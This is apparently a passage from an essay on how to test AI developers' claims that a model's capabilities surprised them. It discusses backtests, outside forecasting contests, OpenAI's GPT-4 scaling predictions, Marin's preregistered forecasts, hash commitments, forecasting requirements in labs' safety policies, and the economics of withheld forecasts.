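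Still, this backtest bears more directly on what developers could have known than the one by Ruan and colleagues. In 2020 there weren't dozens of comparable public models to collect, but OpenAI had its own checkpoints and knew how to fine-tune them, though it lacked the idea of using them this way.

### When there is no trend to extend

Each of these papers covers a few selected tasks in detail. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked all 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often performance improved along a simple, predictable curve as the models' loss fell. Performance followed such a curve on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores either fell as models improved, went up and down, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to interpret or showed no trend.

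Whether a task shows a predictable trend can depend on details of the experiment. Ten of the tasks also appeared in another team's study. CommonsenseQA improved smoothly there but rose and fell in the original study, which offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the original study but not in the second, where the models covered too narrow a range of loss. A developer with only the second study's models could reasonably have concluded that BoolQ was unpredictable.

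The 39% counts only tasks that fit one family of simple curves, and a better method might predict some of the others. Lourie and colleagues also limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better techniques may help. More recently, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) says that well-chosen metrics remove some of the irregularity but not all of it. It adds that loss tracks ability closely across model sizes and designs, as long as the training data stays the same. But companies often change their data between models, so this condition may not hold when they need the forecast.

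A developer who says a particular ability was hard to predict may well be right, even if other abilities of the same model were easy to predict. Testing the claim would require looking at smaller models' scores on that task.

### Watching a single training run

Developers can also look inside a model while it trains. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested whether this gives useful warning, using 30 tiny models that differed only in their random starting points. The ability studied was induction, or continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Harry" was followed by "Potter" once, a model with this ability predicts "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. To do this, a model first needs a simpler component that looks back at the previous token.

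The models learned induction between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe found that the simpler component appeared a median of 975 steps earlier, a lead of about 15% of training. The order in which the models formed this component closely matched the order in which they learned induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). A rule based on falling loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, when the change was already under way.

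Howe's final rule predicted that induction would arrive between 825 and 1,125 steps after the component formed. Howe then tested the rule on new models without changing it further. It was right for all 10 models with a wider design and for 9 out of 10 trained on a new artificial language. Howe had also built models that could never learn induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had too few layers, and the rule gave no false alarms on these.

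The paper lists its failed predictions alongside these successes:

- Howe expected the simpler component to form even in models that could never learn induction, and it didn't. When Howe designed a language in which the component was useful for other reasons, it formed in all 10 such models, so the original rule gave 10 false alarms. A combined rule, which also required early signs of the ability in the model's behaviour, gave none.
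- The fixed delay stopped working when Howe halved the learning rate (how much the model changes at each step) or the number of examples per step. Either change more than doubled the delay. A new rule, that induction arrives at about 1.19 times the step of the first warning, then held in 5 new models out of 5.
- On public models from the Pythia family, the component appeared earlier than Howe had predicted, and loss gave better warning than Howe had predicted.
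- One promising signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning in an earlier set of experiments. It turned out mostly to detect a change Howe had made to the training, and it failed when Howe tested it again.

Those earlier experiments concerned grokking, the long-delayed learning that Burda and Edwards discovered by leaving their addition models running for days. Howe could forecast grokking a median of 10,400 steps ahead in models that recognize handwritten digits. For arithmetic, no rule could forecast it while keeping false alarms to 5%, because models that would never succeed showed more apparent progress than those that would. So it still isn't clear that Burda and Edwards could have had a reliable warning.

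Publishing the failures makes the successes more believable, since readers can see how many things Howe tried. However, the registrations are in Howe's own public code repository, and no third party held them. The models were also small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card, and Howe says the study doesn't establish that the method works on frontier models. For most worrying abilities, nobody knows which component to watch for. A company also typically trains its largest model once, so it can't measure the delay across a set of 30 models or count false alarms on a version that is incapable of learning the ability.

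The study undermines the inference that, because an ability appeared abruptly, nobody could have known when it would appear, but it doesn't show that any developer's past surprise was avoidable.

### What outside forecasters expected

Backtests leave open what well-informed people actually expected. For that, there are forecasts by outsiders with no stake in the announcement. In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt launched a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores that any model would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), he compared the first predictions with the results:

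| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognizing images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH when the contest began was 6.9%. Forecasters expected it to pass 50% in 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was surprisingly fast. The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, but progress on the altered images was slower than they had expected.

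The contest forecasters may not have been trying very hard, since the average payout was about $20 per question, and the contest website limited how wide a range they could give. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety faced no such limit but still put 50.3% at around the 75th percentile for 2026, four years later. The timing was unlucky for all the forecasters, since Google published the MATH result on the day of the deadline. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt wrote that he and experts he had talked to had also underestimated progress. By then he had begun to register his own forecasts.

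The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave similar results with more participants. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people, some of them experts in their subjects and others "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probabilities they assigned to what eventually happened in AI. The formula −log2(p) turns those into bits of surprise:

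| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% (2.2 bits) | 9.3% (3.4 bits) |
| MMLU score | 25% (2.0 bits) | 7.2% (3.8 bits) |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% (1.2 bits) | 20.1% (2.3 bits) |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% (3.5 bits) | 2.3% (5.4 bits) |

These forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend.

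Forecasts for 2025 were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, which they underestimated by 20 percentage points. The improvement may not last. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a mid-January forecast of the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time, which was clearly too low by early March.

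### An outsider's guess about GPT-4

Most of these forecasts concern the best score from any company, so they depend both on how good the next models will be and on who will release one and when. One outsider forecast the score of a single model. In February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4, he estimated its computing power from public information, used scaling laws to predict its loss, and converted that loss into an MMLU score based on the results of earlier models. He predicted 79.4%, above the previous record of 75.2%, but GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

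In his later review, he called the prediction fairly accurate because it was only 8.1% below the true score. A reader objected that the predicted error rate, 20.6%, was about 50% higher than GPT-4's actual rate of 13.6%. Both calculations are correct. The reader's is more useful near the top of the scale, because a model that is right 91% of the time makes nine times as many errors as one that is right 99% of the time.

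Other predictions were less accurate. He expected a text-only model, but GPT-4 could also take in images. A later outside estimate of its computing power was about four times his own. He also tried to check his predicted loss of 1.87. OpenAI hadn't published a comparable figure, so he estimated one from GPT-4's MMLU score, using the same data that had produced the prediction, and got 1.85. The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because he had used the known result to estimate the number he was checking against.

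He thought he could have made the predictions almost as accurately two years earlier, since most of his data dated from 2020 and 2021. He may be right, but he said this when he already knew the answer. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so its staff had been able to test the model for six months by the time he published his forecast.

### Why shared surprise is weak evidence about insiders

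If outside forecasters were badly wrong about a result, the developer's own claim of surprise becomes less far-fetched. It shows that the public evidence didn't make the result obvious. It can also confirm claims about other people. Noam Brown's remark that many people had thought olympiad gold was years away matches what the tournament had recorded: in 2022, even the experts gave it only an 8.6% chance of happening by July 2025. (Those forecasts were nearly three years old by the time of the result, and people may have changed their minds as models improved.)

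But shared surprise doesn't reveal much about what insiders expected. They knew how much computing power they had used and what the latest checkpoints could do, and often they had invented a technique that outsiders hadn't heard of. The outsider who predicted GPT-4 had to guess at numbers that OpenAI's engineers could look up. Outsiders would therefore often be surprised whether or not the developer was. Suppose a result surprises outsiders 90% of the time when it surprised the developer, and 70% of the time when it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, so learning that outsiders were surprised would raise a 50% chance that the developer was surprised to only 56%. (These percentages are invented too.)

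Researchers at AI companies don't always know more than outside forecasters, because they may know nothing about a rival's next model. Steinhardt's contest counted the best score from anyone, so Google's result on MATH could have surprised people at OpenAI as much as it surprised the forecasters. Google's own researchers, however, had the score before they published it and had presumably watched it rise.

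A correct outside forecast is much more informative than a wrong one. If somebody predicted a result using only public information and gave their reasons, the developer could have predicted it too. The GPT-4 forecast is good evidence that OpenAI could have expected a record on MMLU, even though the outsider underestimated the score. A single correct forecast might still be luck, particularly if hundreds of people were guessing, so the forecaster's reasons matter as well as the predicted score. The forecast also doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI had made the calculation.

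## Predictions registered before a model is trained

A developer can register a prediction by writing down a specific forecast and storing it with a date before anyone can know the result. If the developer later says the result surprised it, readers can compare that claim with the forecast. Similarly, leading medical journals have required researchers since 2005 to register a clinical trial before enrolling patients, which makes it harder to swap a disappointing outcome for a better one afterwards.

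### What a registration has to contain

A usable forecast for HumanEval, the set of 164 Python problems that OpenAI's researchers wrote to test Codex, might read: "Model X will solve 50% to 68% of the problems (90% confidence), with one attempt at each, the attached prompt and no tools. This forecast was deposited with an outside registry on 1 March, before training began." It specifies the task, metric, elicitation method, range and date, and it is stored where the company can't alter it. If any of these were missing, the company could reinterpret the forecast later.

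A forecast that a model will be "good at programming" fits almost any result. Even naming a benchmark isn't enough if its questions leak into the training data. OpenAI discovered that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data and left the benchmark out of its results, so there was no valid score against which to check a BIG-bench forecast.

The metric matters because the same model can score very differently under different metrics. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts is over 99%. A company that had registered only the prediction that its model "can solve this problem" could later quote either figure.

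The method used to elicit a capability can change a score almost as much as a new model does. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5, at 48.1% on HumanEval by itself and 65.8% with CodeT, a technique in which the model also writes tests to help choose among its own programs. GPT-4 scored 67.0% without CodeT. Forecasts for newer models also have to specify how much reasoning the model does. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (the document describing the model's tests) shows how performance changes as the model reasons more or less. Registering a separate forecast for each method is safest. When Ruan and colleagues checked their published curves against newer models, the forecasts for plain prompting were somewhat off, though still better than forecasts from computing power alone.

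A registered probability makes it possible to measure how surprising a result was, while a single number such as "about 60%" doesn't show whether 67% should have surprised anyone. If the company gave a 10% chance to any score above 65%, a score in that range carries 3.3 bits of surprise. Companies also need to make their ranges wide enough. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) shows that the standard confidence intervals for scaling laws are too narrow for models much larger than those used to fit them. If a company registered those intervals, results would fall outside them too often, and the company would then have grounds to claim surprise at results it should have allowed for.

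Developers have to register forecasts early, because a team can test the latest checkpoint in the last week of training, and a forecast made then is close to a measurement. If only the company holds the forecasts, it can rewrite them or, more easily, publish only the successful ones. A company that registers 20 forecasts with 90% ranges should expect about two misses, but its record will look perfect if it never mentions them.

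### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI registered two kinds of forecasts for GPT-4. The first was of its final loss on OpenAI's own code, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. They fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computing power and extended it to GPT-4. They made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using any partial results, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

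The second kind was of an ability, writing Python programs. Here the researchers used models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's computing power, and this formula:

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. The formula averages the natural logarithm of the pass rate over a set of problems (E denotes this average) and flips the sign, so a lower figure means a better model. C is computing power as a fraction of GPT-4's, so C = 1 for GPT-4. The researchers estimated the positive constants α and k from the small models.

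Some invented figures show how it works. Suppose the left-hand side is 3.0 for a model at C = 0.00001 and 1.5 for one at C = 0.001. A hundredfold increase in computing power has halved it, so 100^(−k) = 1/2 and k is about 0.15. GPT-4 has another thousand times as much computing power, which multiplies the figure by 1000^(−0.15), or about 0.35:

| Computing power (C) | −E[log(pass rate)] | Typical pass rate |
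|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 3.0 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1 (forecast) | 0.53 | 59% |

The last column undoes the logarithm, giving exp(−0.53), or about 0.59. This is the geometric mean of the pass rates, so the ordinary average would be the same or higher. Small measurement errors change the forecast considerably. If the team had measured 1.4 at C = 0.001, the forecast would have been 64%, and if it had measured 1.6, the forecast would have been 54%.

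OpenAI's researchers excluded the 15 hardest HumanEval coding problems and sorted the other 149 into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them. They registered their predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information available before training began. Their chart for the third-easiest bucket shows GPT-4 almost exactly on the predicted line. They report that their predictions for the other five buckets were nearly as accurate, and that the main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

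The formula may be partly responsible for the miss on the easiest problems. When a model solves nearly everything, a small shortfall looks large on a logarithmic scale. If the forecast were 98% and the result 94%, the formula's left-hand side would be three times the predicted value, even though the model had failed on only four more attempts in every hundred.

OpenAI also gave an example of an ability that remained hard to predict. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One winning task, Hindsight Neglect, describes a bet and its outcome, and asks whether the person was right to take it. The correct answer depends on the odds, but models tended to judge by whether the person had won. Accuracy fell as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone who had extrapolated from the earlier models would have predicted a further decline. OpenAI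 doesn't report having registered a forecast for this task, and other researchers had recently seen similar reversals, so it's hard to say how surprising the result was.

### How far those forecasts can be trusted

OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's performance are much better evidence than anyone's memory. If an OpenAI researcher had said in 2023 that GPT-4's skill at moderately hard Python problems was unexpected, the company's own forecast would have contradicted them. But OpenAI published the forecasts alongside the results and doesn't say where it stored them, so readers must take its word for when it made them. It registered the HumanEval predictions before training ended rather than before it began, so readers must also trust that nobody used a partly trained GPT-4 to make them.

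OpenAI also chose which forecasts to report. It claims to have predicted "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance but does not say how many others it tried and failed to predict. It also reports no forecast for the exams that made the news. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. A registered prediction of that jump would have been far more interesting than one for easy Python problems. On AP biology, the exam Bill Gates had picked as his challenge, GPT-3.5 already scored 4 out of 5 and GPT-4 scored 5, so even a crude forecast of "about the same" would have come close.

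The most serious gap is the 15 hardest problems. If a small model never solves a problem, its measured pass rate is zero, which has no logarithm. The researchers therefore used only problems that every small model in the fit could solve at least once, given enough attempts. The number of attempts needed grows quickly as successes become rarer. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 tries, a team needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The method therefore leaves out abilities that small models show no sign of, which are the most likely to surprise people.

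*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) proposes a way to make predictions for some problems that a model never answers correctly. Researchers measure the model's loss on the correct answer and use it to estimate the pass rate. The relation between loss and pass rate was almost the same in two series of models on HumanEval (slopes of 0.22 and 0.23), but the slope was 0.96 on questions about dates and 0.43 on guessing films from emoji. A developer would therefore have to calibrate the method for each task. The method also requires a known correct answer, so it can't be used on problems that nobody has solved.

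OpenAI may also have been lucky to extrapolate so far. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests a similar formula on the public Pythia models, with a 12-billion-parameter model as the target. On its benchmark, forecasts were reliable only when the largest model in the fit used at least about a hundredth of the target's computing power. Even then, the logarithm of the pass rate was off by about 10%. In the invented example, an error of that size would put the pass rate between 56% and 62%, which is still a useful forecast. OpenAI extrapolated by a factor of a thousand, ten times beyond this limit, though it had more control over the training of its small models than anyone has with Pythia.

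### What happened to the plan

OpenAI wrote in the report that it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and hoped that this would become a common goal in the field. It is unclear whether the company did so, since it had not promised to publish the predictions and could have registered them privately. Its later system cards describe tests on finished models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), for example, covers attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, health questions and the accidental destruction of data. If earlier forecasts were listed next to scores like these, readers could see which results had surprised the company.

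Meta published a forecast of its own in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It wanted to predict how its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, would do on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. The researchers worked in two steps:

1. They trained small models, with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a straight line relating computing power to the probability the models gave to the correct answers (on a logarithmic scale).
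2. They fitted an S-shaped curve from that probability to the share of questions answered correctly, using the small models together with the older Llama 2 models.

Meta's forecast for the 405-billion-parameter model was only slightly too low, which is impressive because that model used 3,800 times as much computing power as the largest of the small models. But the second step of the forecast also relied on Llama 2 models, which were trained with far more computing power than the small ones and provided data on accuracy at higher probabilities. Meta also reports the result for only one benchmark. It presents the method as a way to predict performance before training starts, but does not date the forecast or mention registering it, so the result as described is closer to a successful backtest.

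Another experiment in the same paper shows how forecasts based on small models can be badly wrong. Extra training on school mathematics problems near the end of the run improved the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K by 24%, but made almost no difference to the largest model's score.

### Labs that publish forecasts first

Marin, an open project that began at Stanford in 2024, publishes forecasts before it knows the results. It belongs to Open Athena, a non-profit, and posts its code, plans and training logs as it goes. Dial (2026) writes in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that for big runs the team registers a forecast and then streams the training live. This lets the public see failures as easily as successes.

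Marin's most accurate forecast so far was for Delphi, a series of models it trained to study scaling. According to its *About Delphi*, the team predicted the final loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters, to within 0.2%, using models trained with 300 times less computing power. Marin then tried a harder case, a model with 129 billion parameters that uses only 16 billion of them for any one token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the registered prediction as a loss of 2.252, and *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the run finished within 1% of it.

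An error of 1% is larger than it sounds, because loss changes slowly. Suppose that training could never remove 1.75 of the predicted 2.252, and that b in the scaling law is −0.1. A loss 1% above the forecast is then what the team would expect from a run with only 65% of the computing power. For an error of 0.2%, the figure is 91%. (I.e. with these invented constants, a 1% miss is a moderate mistake and a 0.2% miss a small one.)

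Marin's biggest test is a 535-billion-parameter model, which finished its main training on 5 November 2026. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced that the organization had publicly predicted the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark of how well a model predicts many kinds of text. Open Athena called the prediction a minimum because the team would keep improving the model during the run. In early September, a couple of weeks into training, Hall wrote that everything was matching the predictions. The team later changed the mix of training data.

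The final Paloma score will be harder to interpret than Delphi's loss. Because the forecast has no upper limit, any good result will count as a success, even one so good that it should have surprised the team. The changes during the run also make it hard to tell whether a better score came from an error in the scaling law or from improvements the law didn't include. The team could have avoided these problems by giving an upper limit and by registering a new forecast alongside the old one at each major change.

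Hall says of Marin's large runs that "we know almost exactly what model we'll be getting", and the record supports him for loss. Marin also forecasts scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, but *About Delphi* gives an accuracy figure only for its loss forecasts. Models trained with fewer than about 10^21 arithmetic operations score near chance on these benchmarks, and the models behind the 300-fold forecast all used less training than that. So, like Meta, Marin first predicts the probability of the correct answer, then converts it into a score with a curve fitted to other developers' models. This works for an ability that another developer's model already has, but if no model has yet shown the ability, there is no data to fit the curve to.

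*Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) puts Snowball, a Marin model released in October, nine to fifteen months behind the best openly released models of similar size. By the time Marin forecasts an ability, other models have usually had it for a while, which limits what open labs can show about surprise.

Outsiders can run backtests on the checkpoints of the Allen Institute's OLMo models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used the earlier part of OLMo-3-7B's training to predict its later scores. On ARC Challenge, the paper's new method had a typical error of about 2 percentage points, compared with 7 and 13 for two kinds of curve based on loss. On ARC Easy, a set of simpler questions, the new method was the worst of the three, with an error of about 5 points, and the curve that had been worst on ARC Challenge was nearly perfect. Registering a prediction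 makes a developer choose a method for each test before it knows which will work.

### Secrecy, cost and questions nobody asked

A company can register a forecast before training a model and keep it secret until later. This matters because companies can object that a forecast reveals too much about an unreleased model. A rival who learned that a company expected 90% on a hard benchmark would know roughly how good the next model would be. To keep the forecast secret, the company can use a cryptographic hash function, which turns a document into a short string of characters. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second document that gives the same string. The company publishes the string before training and the document afterwards, and anyone can check that they match. It should add some random text to the document before hashing it, or a rival could hash guesses such as "60%" and "61%" until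 one matched.

A dishonest company could publish cryptographic commitments to fifty different forecasts and reveal only the one that came true. To rule this out, a company would have to number its forecasts and eventually reveal them all, or deposit them with an outside body. It could still keep its computing budget secret by giving only relative figures, as OpenAI did in charts that set GPT-4's computing power to 1.

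Making these predictions takes little extra computing power. Training ten small models, each with at most a thousandth of the main model's computing power, adds at most 1% to the total, and large developers train such models anyway. Meta used its small runs to decide how big Llama 3 should be. It calculated from them that the model should have 402 billion parameters, and built one with 405 billion. Marin publishes forecasts with a full-time staff of only ten.

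Registering a forecast can also limit the model's design. Dial writes that a forecast "only means something" if the team puts effort into it and picks an architecture that it trusts to scale predictably. Marin therefore stayed close to the designs of its two previous large runs, and wanted any major change to be useful enough to justify losing the evidence from those runs. Dial had other reasons for caution too, including a December deadline. A company racing its competitors might reasonably prefer a better model that it can't predict as well. It can then register a wide range, which doesn't limit the design and shows readers that the company was unsure.

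A company that wants its next model to look surprisingly capable might also register a forecast lower than the score it expects. One such forecast would be hard to detect, but fifty would show a pattern, because the results would repeatedly land above the predicted ranges. If the company also published the small models' scores on which it based the forecast, outsiders could redo the calculation.

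The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can register a question they didn't think of, as with Burda and Edwards's accidental days of extra training. Dial calls such "unknown unknowns" the biggest risk on his mind before the 535-billion-parameter run. In the month before launch, he looked for them by using the hardware as much as possible and reading through charts without a particular target. He found, for example, that a setting looked fine until he raised it by 20%, which increased the largest spikes in the training signal from about 6 times the median to about 60 times. He was finding faults in training rather than new abilities, but a company can look for abilities in much the same way by giving testers time to explore without a fixed list of tasks.

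Registered predictions can still help a little with questions nobody thought to ask. A developer can forecast results on a large and varied set of tasks and count the misses. If it gives 90% ranges for 200 tasks, about 20 results should fall outside them. If 60 do, the developer understands its model poorly and should expect surprises on unlisted tasks too. The dated list also records which tasks the developer had considered. If a company says nobody had considered whether its model could find software flaws, but that task is on its list, the claim is false. If the task isn't on the list, the claim is somewhat more believable, although the company may have left it off on purpose.

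## Forecasts that companies make and do not publish

An AI company may make forecasts without registering them. OpenAI published its GPT-4 forecasts alongside the results, but it could have kept them secret. Outsiders checking a company's claim that a capability surprised it usually don't know whether the company has an unpublished forecast.

### Forecasts that guide spending

Companies have to form some expectation before they pay for a large training run. Meta, for example, used small runs to choose the size of Llama 3. Expectations about abilities also influence budgets. Efrati reports in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better versions of itself) a "key part of the investment thesis". Somebody at Google has presumably attached dates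 and sums of money to that thesis, but the quoted phrase includes neither.

Companies' unpublished forecasts may be less useful for testing claims of surprise than they seem, because a company could have hundreds of pages of forecasts about revenue and training loss that don't address whether a model will be able to speak Bengali.

### Forecasts in safety policies

Safeguards take time to build, so a company with a safety policy has a reason to forecast particular abilities. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained the clearest requirement to do so. Staff had to test a model thoroughly once it was well ahead of the last one tested this way, or once six months of improvements in prompting and fine-tuning had built up. They also had to make "informal forecasts" of how much widely available elicitation techniques would improve and how the model would do on the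 same tasks when the next round of tests began.

The findings went into a report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. If they decided to deploy the model, they had to share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. The company had to give other staff a summary and the public "key materials" with sensitive information removed.

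"Well ahead" meant four times the Effective Compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. A model meets that threshold if it performs as well as an older one would have with four times the computing power. To calculate this, staff need a scaling law for relevant material, such as code and science, and they could use the same law to forecast a bigger model's performance. Anthropic called the method an open research question, so the fit may have been rough.

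To keep a model under its existing safeguards, Anthropic's staff had to show that it was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances" in techniques that people could apply after training. Each passing assessment was therefore an implied prediction, and if the model later crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have to say either that those techniques had advanced surprisingly or that its assessment had been wrong.

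The forecasts probably weren't precise. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a buffer, so that tests would give warning while a model was still a factor of six short of a threshold. In a 2024 review, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, the company admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer. It couldn't make confident predictions with its techniques, so it had relied on "rough predictions". It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

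In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* introduced a requirement to make informal forecasts of test results. The requirement lasted until version 3.0 replaced that policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, doesn't include it. If staff followed the requirement, Anthropic has about sixteen months of forecasts that it could compare with its later models' results.

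Version 3.4 still relies on an expectation in its threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice "the rate we'd expect" if AI weren't helping much. In the policy's example, an ordinary year of progress is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 9, so two years of progress in one would be equivalent to multiplying it by 81. But someone has to choose the 9. If they chose 12, the threshold would be 144, and a year of hundredfold progress would no longer cross it.

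The policy also requires progress to be double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without significant AI help. This sets a minimum threshold, so the choice of baseline can only raise it. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had reached the threshold, so it presumably had a baseline in mind. Outsiders can't judge how surprising the acceleration was without knowing when Anthropic chose that baseline.

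Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. At least 200 employees see the full text, while the public version can leave out trade secrets and training details as long as Anthropic acknowledges each omission. The company must get an outside review if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for one. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund welcome the reports but think that Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework". They also say that under the old policy, reaching a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. A written forecast that a threshold was close would have been unwelcome for the same reason.

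The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework made the Preparedness team responsible for "forecasting of risks" and for regular reports to an internal Safety Advisory Group. That wording doesn't specify what a forecast must contain. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), concentrates on three areas of dangerous capability. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the new version doesn't discuss the details of the capability tests. An outsider therefore couldn't tell from Version 2 which scores a forecast should cover.

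Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, relies on early-warning tests. The company sets the alert threshold far enough below a dangerous level to go off before a model gets there. To choose this margin, the company has to guess how much models will improve before the next test, but the framework requires the margin rather than a written forecast. Outsiders see the company's later assessments of finished models. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on whether the model has reached dangerous levels in areas such as cybersecurity and manipulation.

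### What silence shows

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a seller can't gain by hiding information about a product if buyers know the seller has it. The argument also applies to forecasts. Suppose five companies each say an ability surprised them, and each has a forecast on file. Outsiders know the forecasts gave the ability a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance, but not which company made which.

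If all five stay silent, outsiders assume the average, 50%. The companies with forecasts of 10% and 30% would look more sincere if they published, so they do. The silent companies now average 70%, so the one with 50% publishes too. That leaves 70% and 90%, which average 80%, so the company with 70% also publishes. Outsiders can now work out that the one company still silent had a forecast of 90%. Economists call this process unraveling.

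Unraveling requires that companies lose nothing by publishing and that everyone knows the forecasts exist. The table shows how the example changes if these conditions fail. In the 25-point case, a company publishes only if doing so lowers outsiders' estimate by more than 25 percentage points. Companies without a forecast would have given the ability a 50% chance on average.

| Cost of publishing | Companies with a forecast | Average probability outsiders should infer from silence |
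|---|---|---|
| None | All | 90% |
| 25 points | All | 70% |
| None | Half | 59% |
| None | One in five | 53% |
| 25 points | Half | 54% |

In the last row, silence raises the estimate only slightly, from 50% to 54%. Even the company with a 30% forecast does not publish it, although doing so would have supported its claim.

AI companies are probably closer to the bottom of this table than the top. Publishing a forecast can help competitors, and Anthropic's policy lists trade secrets and training methods among its reasons for redacting Risk Reports. That risk falls as a model ages. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and would give away little by publishing what it expected of the model, so secrecy is a weak excuse for not doing so. But quite possibly nobody at OpenAI wrote down a forecast of how well GPT-3 would handle Italian.

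If a developer's written policy requires forecasts, outsiders have reason to think a forecast exists, so they can infer more from the developer's silence about it. Someone who doubts a claim that the capabilities of a model Anthropic tested in 2025 were a surprise can ask to see the informal forecasts its policy required. Since February 2026, Anthropic has been able to reply that its policy doesn't require any.

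It is also unclear which forecasts a company would want to publish. If it wants to claim surprise and also reassure investors, it may prefer to publish nothing. Readers may not hold that silence against it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found in laboratory experiments that people weren't suspicious enough of withheld information.

### Publishing only some forecasts

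A company can hide its misses by publishing only its successful forecasts, but it can also publish only the misses. Suppose it makes 50 forecasts, each giving an ability a 10% chance of appearing, and five of the abilities appear. The forecasts were perfectly calibrated, because 10% of the abilities appeared. But if the company publishes only the five forecasts for those abilities, it will have genuine, dated evidence of five surprises of 3.3 bits each, and readers will conclude that it has little idea what its models will do.

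Both kinds of selection can support a claim of surprise. If a company publishes several successful forecasts, people will trust its judgment, and a later announcement that even its own researchers were surprised will sound more dramatic.

### What companies have disclosed

Anthropic has released some information about its staff's expectations. *The AI expectations gap*, which it published in October 2026, reports that 91% of the employees who responded to a survey expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do and differed mainly about the future.

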